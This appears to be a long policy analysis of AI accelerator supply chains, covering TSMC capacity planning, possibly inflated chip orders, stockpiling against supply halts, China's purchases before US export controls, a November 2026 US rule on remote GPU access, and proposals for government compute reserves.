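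TSMC has another reason for caution that Wei didn't mention. A customer that can't get chips this year will mostly wait, because no other company can make them in the same quantity. TSMC therefore loses little by building too few factories, while an empty factory costs it billions. Under the newsvendor rule, TSMC should build less capacity than it expects customers to need, even if they would lose far more from a shortage than it would from a surplus. According to CNAS, TSMC also reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices.

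The caution has weakened as the boom has continued. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment plan to $60 billion to $64 billion and announced another $100 billion for Arizona, though Wei said the timing would depend on the market. In October he said that TSMC had nearly 25 building projects under way and did not intend to leave business to others (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Analysts' forecasts for its 2027 investment averaged $75 billion and went as high as $90 billion. TSMC's expansion may partly reflect pressure from Samsung and Intel, which several American companies have approached.

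### Are AI orders inflated?

The best evidence that AI orders reflect real demand is that buyers use what they receive. CNAS quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said in October 2025 that demand had exceeded supply even as the company opened more capacity. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said in January that the company's need for compute had grown faster than its supply. Rental prices are more convincing than these statements, because executives who are spending this much have to justify it to investors. Rents for old chips would hardly have risen as they did in 2026 if new ones were sitting unused.

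Some buyers have also backed their orders with financial commitments. Micron's customers have committed $32 billion, and the company has reportedly sold 75 percent of its 2027 supply, according to The Culled Criterion's *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut*. The site uses AI to help produce its articles, so these figures need a more reliable source, but they are consistent with Nvidia's much larger commitments to its own suppliers.

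Those commitments could also reflect over-ordering. They have grown much faster than Nvidia's revenue, which is roughly what a memory maker would see under the bullwhip effect, although longer contracts and higher memory prices explain part of the rise.

Orders can be inflated even if nobody double-books at TSMC. A developer that asks four cloud companies to quote for the same cluster may lead all four to plan for it and order chips. Wei said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what TSMC could produce. In the example above, the supplier receives orders for four times its output when buyers need only twice its output. In October 2026 customers were still raising their requests, and Wei couldn't say whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Requests would rise if needs were growing, but also if buyers were competing for rationed supply.

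A small exaggeration in customers' forecasts would be enough to create the appearance of a shortage. On a scale where Nvidia's revenue this year is 100, its customers' forecasts for next year come to 200 and it expects to supply 175. If the forecasts overstated real needs by 14 percent, that would account for the whole gap.

Long lead times elsewhere in the chip industry encourage buyers to exaggerate their needs. Liu (2026), in *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity*, reported in July that the chip maker ADI was urging customers to order early because some of its products took six months to deliver. Lead times for one kind of STMicroelectronics chip had lengthened to 52 weeks, and distributors were asking customers about their needs for all of 2027. Buyers of ordinary chips like these can often find a second supplier and place the same order with both.

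The critic Ed Zitron goes much further. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) estimates that over $200 billion of GPUs are sitting in warehouses, which exceeds Nvidia's total revenue in the two quarters to July. High GPU rental prices don't rule this out, since running machines stay scarce if the new ones have no power. But TSMC would have had to overlook about half a year of Nvidia's sales when it checked on data centres, which seems unlikely. A smaller stockpile is quite plausible, because chips often arrive before the data centre is ready.

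Supplier-financed demand is harder to judge. When Nvidia guarantees a neocloud's revenue, the neocloud's orders still lead to real machines, but they are weaker evidence that customers want the computing, because Nvidia bears part of the risk if they don't. Nvidia's agreements with AI clouds are small compared with its annual sales, but its other guarantees are up to three times as large and could matter more. The Culled Criterion suggests that the shortage may end when neoclouds can no longer borrow, before factories catch up with demand.

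Chips delivered so far seem to have met mostly real demand, but requests for 2027 and 2028 are probably somewhat too high. The first real sign of this excess came in late November, with reports of unsold servers and falling rental prices, though other price reports from early December contradict them. Outsiders cannot tell how large the excess is, because even the buyers may not know which plans they will carry out.

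### What better contracts can fix

The simplest remedy is to ration by past purchases instead of current orders, as General Motors has done with its dealers. In the example, each buyer would get 50 chips whatever it asked for, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating. But a new company with no purchase history would get nothing, and a fast-growing one would get too little.

Non-cancellable orders make exaggeration risky, but less so in a severe shortage. Suppose buyer A loses $24,000 for each missing chip and $16,000 for each idle one, as in the newsvendor example. If the shortage continues, ordering 200 chips brings A 25 extra, worth $600,000. If the supplier has enough for everyone, A must take 100 chips it doesn't need, which costs it $1.6 million. Exaggerating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a shortage is above 1.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or about 73 percent. If A can cancel for free,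 exaggerating is worthwhile at any chance of a shortage. Buyers who were nearly certain of a shortage in 2026 thus had reason to exaggerate even when orders were binding.

A refundable deposit adds little to the cost of over-ordering. If A pays 20 percent of the $40,000 price on each chip it orders, the deposits on the extra 100 chips tie up $800,000. A year's interest on that at 8 percent is $64,000, or $2,560 for each of the 25 chips A gains. That is about a tenth of what a missing chip would cost.

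Deposits do more to persuade a supplier to build. For example, a factory might cost $20 billion and earn $30 billion if demand lasts but only $8 billion if it fades. It is worth building if the chance of lasting demand is above about 55 percent. If customers pay $6 billion in advance and forfeit it when they fail to buy, the factory brings in $14 billion if demand fades, and the required chance falls to about 38 percent. The deposit is less reassuring if the customer borrowed the money and a supplier guaranteed the loan.

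Shared forecasts help when they become binding in stages. Lee and colleagues describe such contracts at Hewlett-Packard and Sun. The buyer gives a first forecast 18 weeks before delivery, can change it by up to 30 percent four weeks later, and can change the revised figure by up to 15 percent four weeks after that to set the final order. A first forecast of 100 can therefore lead to an order of between about 60 and 150. TSMC, however, now starts planning with customers two to three years ahead, and a developer whose compute grows 2.2-fold a year will need almost five times as much after two years. Few developers could keep within such limits, and a supplier that allowed wider ones would learn much less from the forecasts.

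Information about actual use is more valuable than any forecast, because a buyer can't inflate it as easily. Lee and colleagues recommended that manufacturers look at sales in shops instead of distributors' orders, and Wei's inspections of data centres apply the same idea. Lee and colleagues left open why a buyer would share such data, but cloud companies have a reason to do so in a shortage, since showing TSMC a finished building that lacks only chips may win them a larger share of its chips. Even accurate data on use can't show whether today's customers will still be paying for the machines when a factory started now begins production.

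## What happens when supply is cut off

When a factory stops production or a government forbids a sale, a buyer has to manage with what it already holds, however good its contracts are. How long it can manage depends on which part of the supply stops, how long the stoppage lasts, and whether its rivals have lost their supply too.

### Where a few firms carry the chain

TSMC is usually said to make about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, but that figure is a little old. CNAS took it from a 2024 article, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, gives over 90 percent as of 2023. Both figures predate most of the output of TSMC's first American plant. That plant changes where some of the chips come from, but TSMC still makes them.

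A developer can't avoid TSMC by switching chip designers. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's accelerators provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. TSMC makes the logic dies for all three companies. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but a designer would have to rework its chip for their processes, which would probably take more than a year.

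The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is somewhat safer because it comes from three companies instead of one. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of theirs in South Korea, and Micron has large memory plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia will use about 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026. If Samsung or Micron stopped production, the remaining two companies could probably still supply Nvidia in full, but only by cutting deliveries to other chip designers. If SK Hynix, the largest of the three, stopped, Samsung and Micron might not be able to supply Nvidia in full even then. CXMT in China is the closest to being a fourth supplier. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected it to make just under 15 percent of the world's DRAM in 2026, but very little of that is HBM.

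ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If it stopped shipping them, the machines already in factories would keep working as long as they had spare parts and maintenance. Chip production would stop expanding, but AI developers might not notice for a year or two.

Stoppages at the other points would reach them much sooner. The times below use Epoch AI's assumed lags between each step and the sale of an accelerator.

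| What stops | Who supplies it | When accelerator deliveries would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC | About 12 weeks after the last wafers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 8 weeks after the last stacks |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | About 8 weeks after the last packages |
| New lithography machines | ASML | Deliveries continue but stop growing after a year or more |

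If TSMC stops production for six months, accelerators keep arriving for about three months and then stop arriving for six. The three-month delay gives developers warning of the gap but doesn't shorten it. Stored parts shorten the gap only if the chip designer holds more of them than it needs for normal production.

### How much the new plants could replace

TSMC's first fab in Arizona now makes 4-nanometre chips, the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin accelerators need 3-nanometre chips, which TSMC plans to make in its second Arizona fab from the second half of 2027. If production in Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, the United States could still make logic dies for some accelerators, but not for the newest ones.

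TSMC had planned six fabs in Arizona for $165 billion before it announced another $100 billion in July. It said in 2025 that about 30 percent of its 2-nanometre and more advanced capacity would be there once the original plan was complete. That would be a substantial reserve for the 2030s, but most of the capacity would still be in Taiwan. The Arizona plants also depend on Taiwanese engineers and suppliers, and it is hard to know how long they could run without them.

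Cytera (2026) argues in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* that the United States will never be entirely self-sufficient in chips and should instead support the weak points between factories. The government seems to agree, and in the summer it proposed $874 million for seven companies, including up to $300 million for optical data links at GlobalFoundries, $245 million for a new kind of AI memory and $140 million for equipment that stacks and connects chips. The total is only about 1.4 percent of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026 and will do little to reduce US dependence on Taiwan, though it may well be a sensible use of a small budget.

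### How many spare chips it takes to cover a halt

Suppose a developer has an installed base S and plans to multiply it by g every year. After T years it expects to have S × g^T. If nothing arrives in that time, its spare chips have to make up the whole difference:

spare chips needed = S × (g^T − 1)

Epoch AI's growth rate for OpenAI was 2.2-fold a year. To keep growing at that rate through a one-year halt in supply, a developer would need a stockpile equal to 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 times the computing power it already runs. It would need far fewer chips if it stopped growing and only replaced those that failed. The last column uses the illustrative failure rate of 5 percent a year from the earlier example.

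| Length of halt | To keep growing 2.2-fold a year | To keep growing threefold a year | To replace failed chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 3 months | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 6 months | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 1 year | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 years | 3.84 | 8.00 | 0.10 |

A developer with a reserve equal to a fifth of its installed base could keep growing its computing power 2.2-fold a year for about 12 weeks after supply is cut off (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 0.23 years). If used only to replace failed chips, the same reserve would last four years.

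The 2.2 is probably too low for this purpose because it measures the value of OpenAI's compute in dollars, and a dollar has generally bought more computing each year. The world's stock tripled in 2025, though growth has since slowed. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if the world had 3 units at the end of 2025, 2 of them added that year, it would add 5 in 2026 and reach 8, a 2.7-fold increase. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives 2.6-fold for the latest year. With 2.6-fold growth, covering a one-year halt would take a reserve of 1.6 times the installed base.

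A reserve of this kind also has to grow as fast as the developer does. To stay ready for a one-year halt in supply, the developer must own today everything it would otherwise own a year from now. A single company could do this by buying early and leaving less for others, but the whole industry couldn't. If computing power triples each year, a one-year reserve for the whole industry would be twice the world's installed base, which is all the chips factories will make in the next year.

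A reserve is expensive even for one company. A year's cover for OpenAI's $15 billion of compute in 2025 would have cost about $18 billion. In the newsvendor example, an idle chip costs 40 percent of its price each year, so this reserve would cost $7.2 billion a year to hold. If, for illustration, the chance of a one-year halt were 2 percent a year, the reserve would have to save the company $360 billion during the halt to break even, or 24 times the value of the compute the company runs. At the example's lower idle cost of 10 percent, it would still have to save $90 billion.

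If supply stops for everyone, a developer without a reserve falls behind only if a rival has one, which further lowers the value of a reserve. A reserve is worth more when a government cuts off one buyer but not its competitors, because that buyer's share of the world's compute then shrinks every month.

The formula leaves out software. Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute produced about 1.8 times as much. Part of that gain came from better chips, and that part would end if supply were cut off, but programmers could keep improving the software. If they raised the output of each chip by half in a year, a developer that wanted 2.2 times its present output would need spare chips equal to 0.47 times its installed base instead of 1.2 times. The developer would still be behind its original plan, which presumably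 included better software as well as more chips.

### Earthquakes, power and materials

Short production stoppages are common in Taiwan, and TSMC has handled them well so far. TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024. An earthquake in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion after insurance, well under 1 percent of that quarter's revenue.

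A worse earthquake could do much more damage than the length of the stoppage would suggest. Advanced wafers go through hundreds of steps over several months, and sudden shaking or a loss of power can ruin those in the machines. If TSMC lost every wafer in progress, it would lose perhaps three months of output even if it restarted the next day. To stay on plan, a developer growing its computing power 2.2-fold a year would need spare chips equal to 22 percent of its installed base. Holding that many would be expensive but possible, and the developer might not need any if it moved computing power from research to customers for a quarter.

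Electricity is another weak point because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates close to half of its power. A long interruption to shipping, from a typhoon or a military exercise, could force Taiwan to ration electricity. TSMC would probably be among the last customers to lose power, but many of its suppliers are smaller companies without that protection.

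Stocks work best for materials, because a factory uses them in small amounts and most stay usable in storage. In March 2022, the war in Ukraine shut down two companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas that lithography lasers need. Chip makers kept running by using their stored neon and buying more from other suppliers, some of which they had found after a price rise in 2014.

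A material can also run short because a government withholds it. Patel and colleagues describe how China cut off rare earth minerals and magnets from the United States in response to American chip controls. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to let Nvidia resume selling GPUs to China to restart the shipments. A stock of magnets would have given American companies more time and their government a stronger position.

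### A war or blockade around Taiwan

Losing Taiwan's output for years would be a far larger disruption. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of its annual output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. Chips account for a large part of both figures. Both estimates depend on guesses about how long the fighting would last and who would join it, so they indicate only the rough scale of the losses.

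A blockade could stop chip production even though finished chips are light and usually leave by air, because TSMC needs fuel, chemicals and spare parts to arrive, and the gas would run out within weeks. If the blockade ended before anyone damaged the fabs, production could presumably restart within months. After a war, the world might have to replace the fabs elsewhere. CNAS's estimate of two to four years for a new fab assumes that builders can get equipment and trained staff, but every chip maker would then want both at once.

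No developer could stockpile enough chips to sustain 2.2-fold annual growth through a three-year halt in supply, which would take a reserve of 9.6 times the installed base. If TSMC's Arizona plants kept 30 percent of planned deliveries going, the figure would fall to 6.7. A developer could still keep most of its existing chips running. Most of the world's AI compute is less than two years old, and with 5 percent of chips failing each year, 86 percent would still be running after three years without any spares. A reserve of about 15 percent of the installed base would keep the full number running.

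AI services would therefore continue after the loss of Taiwan's chip supply, at roughly the same scale as before. To build new models, developers would have to divert computing power from customers or find better methods. The companies with the most installed chips would keep their lead for as long as the halt lasted, because nobody could buy enough chips to catch up.

If supply were cut off, there would be no new machines to put in half-built data centres. A large stock of powered space is therefore a poor hedge against this risk, although it is a good hedge against an ordinary shortage of sites. Spare parts for machines already running are a much better purchase, and they are cheap enough that a developer could buy several years' worth without estimating how likely a war is.

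### China's purchases before the controls

Chinese companies have already experienced a supply cut-off imposed by law. The United States has restricted their access to advanced chips in stages since October 2022, and they usually expected the next stage before it came.

Chinese companies began by buying finished accelerators. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. New American export rules covered those chips that October, before most were due to arrive. CSIS cites estimates that over a million downgraded Nvidia chips have also reached China through grey markets since 2022. Nvidia could legally sell some of those models to China for long periods, so the estimates may include ordinary sales.

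Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled parts. In 2024 it used a front company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC, which Epoch AI describes as a successful evasion of American controls. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) gives CSIS's estimate of over 2 million logic dies, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. Huawei's main product in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies and the older 910B uses one, so the 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship that year would need about 1.46 million dies. At that rate, the difference between the two estimates equals more than seven months of production.

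The largest purchase was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks from all suppliers, including 11.4 million from Samsung. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stock was enough for about 1.6 million chips if none were lost in packaging.

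Chinese firms also bought the machines that make chips. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on factory equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls about six months late, if they did at all, and Chinese companies used those months to order several years' worth of equipment. CXMT stocked up in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which had not happened by September 2025.

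All of this depended on advance warning. Patel and colleagues blame the American government and the press for signalling the memory controls months before they came out. Earthquakes come without such warning, so a developer that wants a stockpile in case of one has to pay for it through all the years when none happens.

### How long the stocks lasted

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory by the end of the year and Huawei to run out of TSMC-made dies by about June 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that China still had some of the memory at the start of 2026, and explained its assumptions in enough detail for readers to follow them.

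Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei built about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. The finished chips contain 6.08 million stacks. If packaging ruined a fifth of the chips, Huawei used 6.08 ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks and had 2.8 million left. At the same loss rate, those would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

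The remaining stock would make about 150,000 chips if 70 percent survived packaging, and about 410,000 if 90 percent did. Memory smuggled in during 2025 meant less of the stock was used that year, which Epoch AI thinks left enough for another 150,000 chips in 2026. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it inferred the amount from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to be gone by the end of 2026. It would then have lasted between one and two years after the controls, including the help from smuggling. These are the sources of memory behind the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026:

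| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total is much higher than Patel and colleagues predicted. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models. Huawei used slower memory anyway in the 950PR, a chip for processing the user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. The 950PR holds as much memory as the 910C but moves data half as fast.

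This kind of substitution maintained the number of chips better than it did computing power. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100, and its totals imply about 0.8 of an H100 for the 910C. Without the stockpile and the smuggling, Huawei would have had 990,000 chips in 2026, equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s. The 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues counted for 2025 had about the same total computing power. Chinese suppliers could therefore replace the computing power that the stockpile had provided in 2025, while Nvidia's output kept growing.

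Memory ran short before logic because China could make its own logic dies but almost no HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000. SMIC's dies are not as good as TSMC's. Huawei reduced the 950's two dies to about 400 square millimetres each, from about 665 in the 910C, probably because too many large dies from SMIC would have had defects. In trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not for more access to TSMC or lithography machines, which suggests they also saw memory as the bottleneck.

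A company that can't store everything should therefore first stockpile the part that would take longest to replace, even if another part costs more. Huawei may not have had much choice, since it could buy only what Samsung and TSMC would sell before the rules changed. It still ended up with more dies than it had memory for, and the surplus dies were worth little without it.

China's stockpile took a year or more to use, but it was small compared with Nvidia's output. All 13 million stacks would have been enough to make chips equal to about 1.3 million H100s, or about three weeks of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

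The chipmaking machines will probably matter for longer than the memory did, because a machine keeps producing after it is bought. CXMT processed about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028.

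This will not bring Huawei level with Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are improving faster, so Epoch AI still expects Huawei's output from Chinese memory alone to be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. But that output would be growing, while a stockpile of memory stacks could only have delayed the decline. For a country that expects to lose its supply permanently, buying machines is probably a better use of money than stockpiling memory, provided it can keep getting parts for them.

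### Nvidia's switch from the H200 to Vera Rubin

When legal restrictions cut off a buyer, the factories keep running and the supplier can sell their output to someone else. In March 2026, uncertainty about American and Chinese rules was holding up sales of Nvidia's H200 in China. Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, for which it already had orders from OpenAI, Google and other American companies. A person familiar with the decision, quoted by CNAS, said Nvidia had to move on to "what it can achieve with certainty".

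When the H20 lost its market in the spring of 2025, Nvidia had to write down chips it couldn't sell. The decision to reassign H200 capacity meant for Chinese buyers was much easier, because chips were scarce and other customers were waiting for whatever Nvidia could make. But the Chinese buyers lost their place in the queue. Even if both governments had approved the sales a month later, Nvidia would have had to find new capacity for them, so a pause in licensing can interrupt deliveries for much longer than the pause itself.

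CNAS uses the episode to argue that every chip for China means one fewer for the United States and its allies. The argument is more convincing for memory and packaging than for wafers. The H200 uses an older generation of TSMC's process than Vera Rubin does, so TSMC can't simply make one chip on the other's production line, although it can convert some equipment over time. The two chips also use different generations of HBM, but the same three companies make both from the same pool of memory wafers. CNAS also points out that American rules require exporters of H200s to certify that the sales take no capacity from the American market. It doubts any company could honestly promise this while its products share suppliers, and Nvidia's decision supports that doubt.

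### The American rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in another country, which gave it a kind of buffer without smuggling. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect a rule restricting such rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits on shipping chips.

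According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that serve those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation.

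That limit is low for frontier AI, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so about 760 H100s reach the limit. A B300 scores 54,000 at its peak rate for 4-bit operations, so it takes about 220 of them, or roughly three of Nvidia's standard racks. Owners can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

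The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. US-headquartered companies are exempt for qualifying projects in these countries, though exporters must report the transactions. A US hyperscaler can therefore still get chips for a data centre in Malaysia, while a local cloud company has to apply for a licence and wait. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect had a conditional grace period of 30 days.

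Another part of the rule affects the route Huawei used to get its dies from TSMC. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres and need a licence, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is not on an approved list. This might have stopped the 2024 purchase, but it does not affect the dies Huawei has already used.

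For companies that rent computing power, the most important provision covers machines already running. A data centre that was providing significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or it may "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company. A Chinese developer that relies on leases could therefore lose computing power it is already using, which didn't happen to Huawei when the memory controls cut off new supplies.

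Much is still uncertain. The penalty applies to the data centre's future purchases, so an owner that doesn't need more American chips may decide to keep its Chinese customers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", and the companies that built data centres believing the opposite have a strong reason to challenge them.

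## Proposals for government reserves of computing power

A government that suddenly needs a lot of computing power has to rent it, requisition it or own it already. In May 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to secure compute in advance, much as the United States stores oil. A few weeks earlier, a US Space Force officer had argued that the government should leave the machines with cloud companies and contract for the right to use them in an emergency.

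### OpenAI's letter to Congress

OpenAI addressed its letter of 26 May to the party leaders of both chambers of Congress. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argued that frontier models improve in months while new compute takes much longer to bring into service, so a government that waits for a new model before ordering the machines to run it will always be behind. Lehane wanted Congress and the administration to arrange a dedicated supply of "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centres, energy and the technicians to run them.

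The lead times support his argument. The cluster in the earlier example took 22 months from order to opening, or 14 with a powered building ready, and developers now release several models in that time. But long lead times are a reason to order early, which every large buyer already tries to do. A reserve is for needs that nobody can schedule, such as a wave of cyberattacks. The letter has little detail on those needs, and it doesn't specify a quantity, a cost or a rule for when the government would draw on the supply.

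Lehane's main example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because Los Alamos already had the machine, it could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research when the model became available. But the laboratory had bought Venado for its regular scientific work, not as a reserve.

Such an advantage can expire quickly. Venado's accelerators are from Nvidia's Hopper generation, but by May 2026 the newest versions of ChatGPT required the later Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. If that requirement applies at Los Alamos too, Venado can no longer run the models that Lehane wants the government to have.

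OpenAI would profit from the purchases it recommends, since it sells models to the government and the letter promotes two of its cybersecurity products. New chips would also remove a disadvantage it had against Anthropic, whose rival model, Mythos, could run on the older chips that the intelligence agencies already had.

The company had already asked for public help in October 2025, when it proposed a national reserve of the raw materials for AI systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Shortly afterwards its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of data centres, a remark she soon withdrew. In the October letter, OpenAI (2025) said its planned sites would total nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion of investment. A large government order would compete with those sites for chips, so the company has conflicting interests. This doesn't make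 Lehane's argument about timing wrong, but Congress should get its estimate of the quantity from someone else.

### Money requested and money approved

Lehane was responding to a shortage that the New York Times had reported four days earlier. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to give the intelligence agencies access to advanced chips, but Congress still had to agree. The administration was moving $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner.

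At Jensen Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, $9 billion would pay for about 0.15 gigawatts, or one-eightieth of the 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems that OpenAI has or plans to have. Nvidia's expected prices at its Portsmouth campus imply a cost of $150,000 to $200,000 per accelerator, including its share of the site, so $9 billion would cover 45,000 to 60,000 accelerators. The true number is probably lower because secure buildings cost more.

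Money can't solve the problem quickly. The agencies mainly run their classified models on Amazon's cloud, in data centres physically separate from its commercial ones, and Amazon can't simply convert a commercial site. Grace Blackwell also needs liquid cooling and far more electricity than older sites can supply. An intelligence agency, like a developer with no powered space, would therefore get little use from chips in storage.

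The Pentagon had made a larger request. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for fiscal 2027, called the AI Arsenal, to build hardened, government-owned data centres at several sites and fill them with accelerators. By the same arithmetic, it would buy 150,000 to 200,000 accelerators. The two requests may overlap, since the National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon.

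The AI Arsenal depended at least partly on a $350 billion defence package that Congress would have to pass separately from the regular budget. In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said that package was "not going to happen", though he thought a smaller one might be possible, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package's spending into their regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* highlights munitions, missile defence, fighter aircraft and drones, so the AI Arsenal does not seem to have been a leading priority, though the bill could still include some money for it.

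The intelligence agencies' request is harder to trace in public documents. In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a bill that it said would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models. The unclassified text gives no amount, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The amounts in the Senate's version are in a classified annex, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which gives the public total requested for the National Intelligence Program as $81.9 billion. If that total included the $9 billion, accelerators and their data centres would account for 11 percent of it, which suggests that repeating the purchase every few years would be hard.

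New accelerators are also of little use to a military command that can't afford software to run on them. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, notes that an $87.6 billion emergency request in June included no dedicated money for the AI software that the president had just ordered the military to adopt. Most commands buy such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war had drained those accounts. Lackey's employer sells military planning software and says it would benefit from dedicated funding.

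### How far the comparison with oil holds

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. It can store about 700 million barrels of crude oil in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. In a disruption, the president can order oil sold or lent to companies. Lehane acknowledged that oil and compute differ but did not discuss how.

When the government releases oil from its reserve, refiners buy it and the price falls for everyone. Lehane's compute reserve would instead run the government's own models, so a hospital or power company short of compute would get nothing from it directly.

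By the estimates above, a stored accelerator loses about a quarter of its value each year, whereas crude oil keeps for decades in a salt cavern. Lehane in effect acknowledges this in his letter by asking for compute that is "refreshable" and for more than a single round of funding. Replacing a quarter of a $6 billion stock of machines each year to keep the reserve up to date would cost the government $1.5 billion annually.

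Accelerators are much less interchangeable than grades of oil, since most refineries can use several grades. A model prepared for Nvidia's chips needs engineering work before it runs well on Google's, and the newest ChatGPT would not run at all on the agencies' older Nvidia chips. A government that fills a reserve with one kind of machine therefore limits which companies' models it can use in an emergency. It could reduce this risk by buying several kinds, but the clusters of each would be smaller.

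Secrecy divides the stock further. Machines on a top-secret network can't easily help an agency that works on an unclassified one.

Unlike stored oil, an idle accelerator wastes computing time that nobody can recover. However, a government can use its accelerators every day and still have them in an emergency, whereas it can burn a barrel of oil only once. Drawn down at its maximum rate of about 4.4 million barrels a day, a full petroleum reserve would be empty in a little over five months. A cluster could keep running throughout an emergency of any length, losing only the chips that fail.

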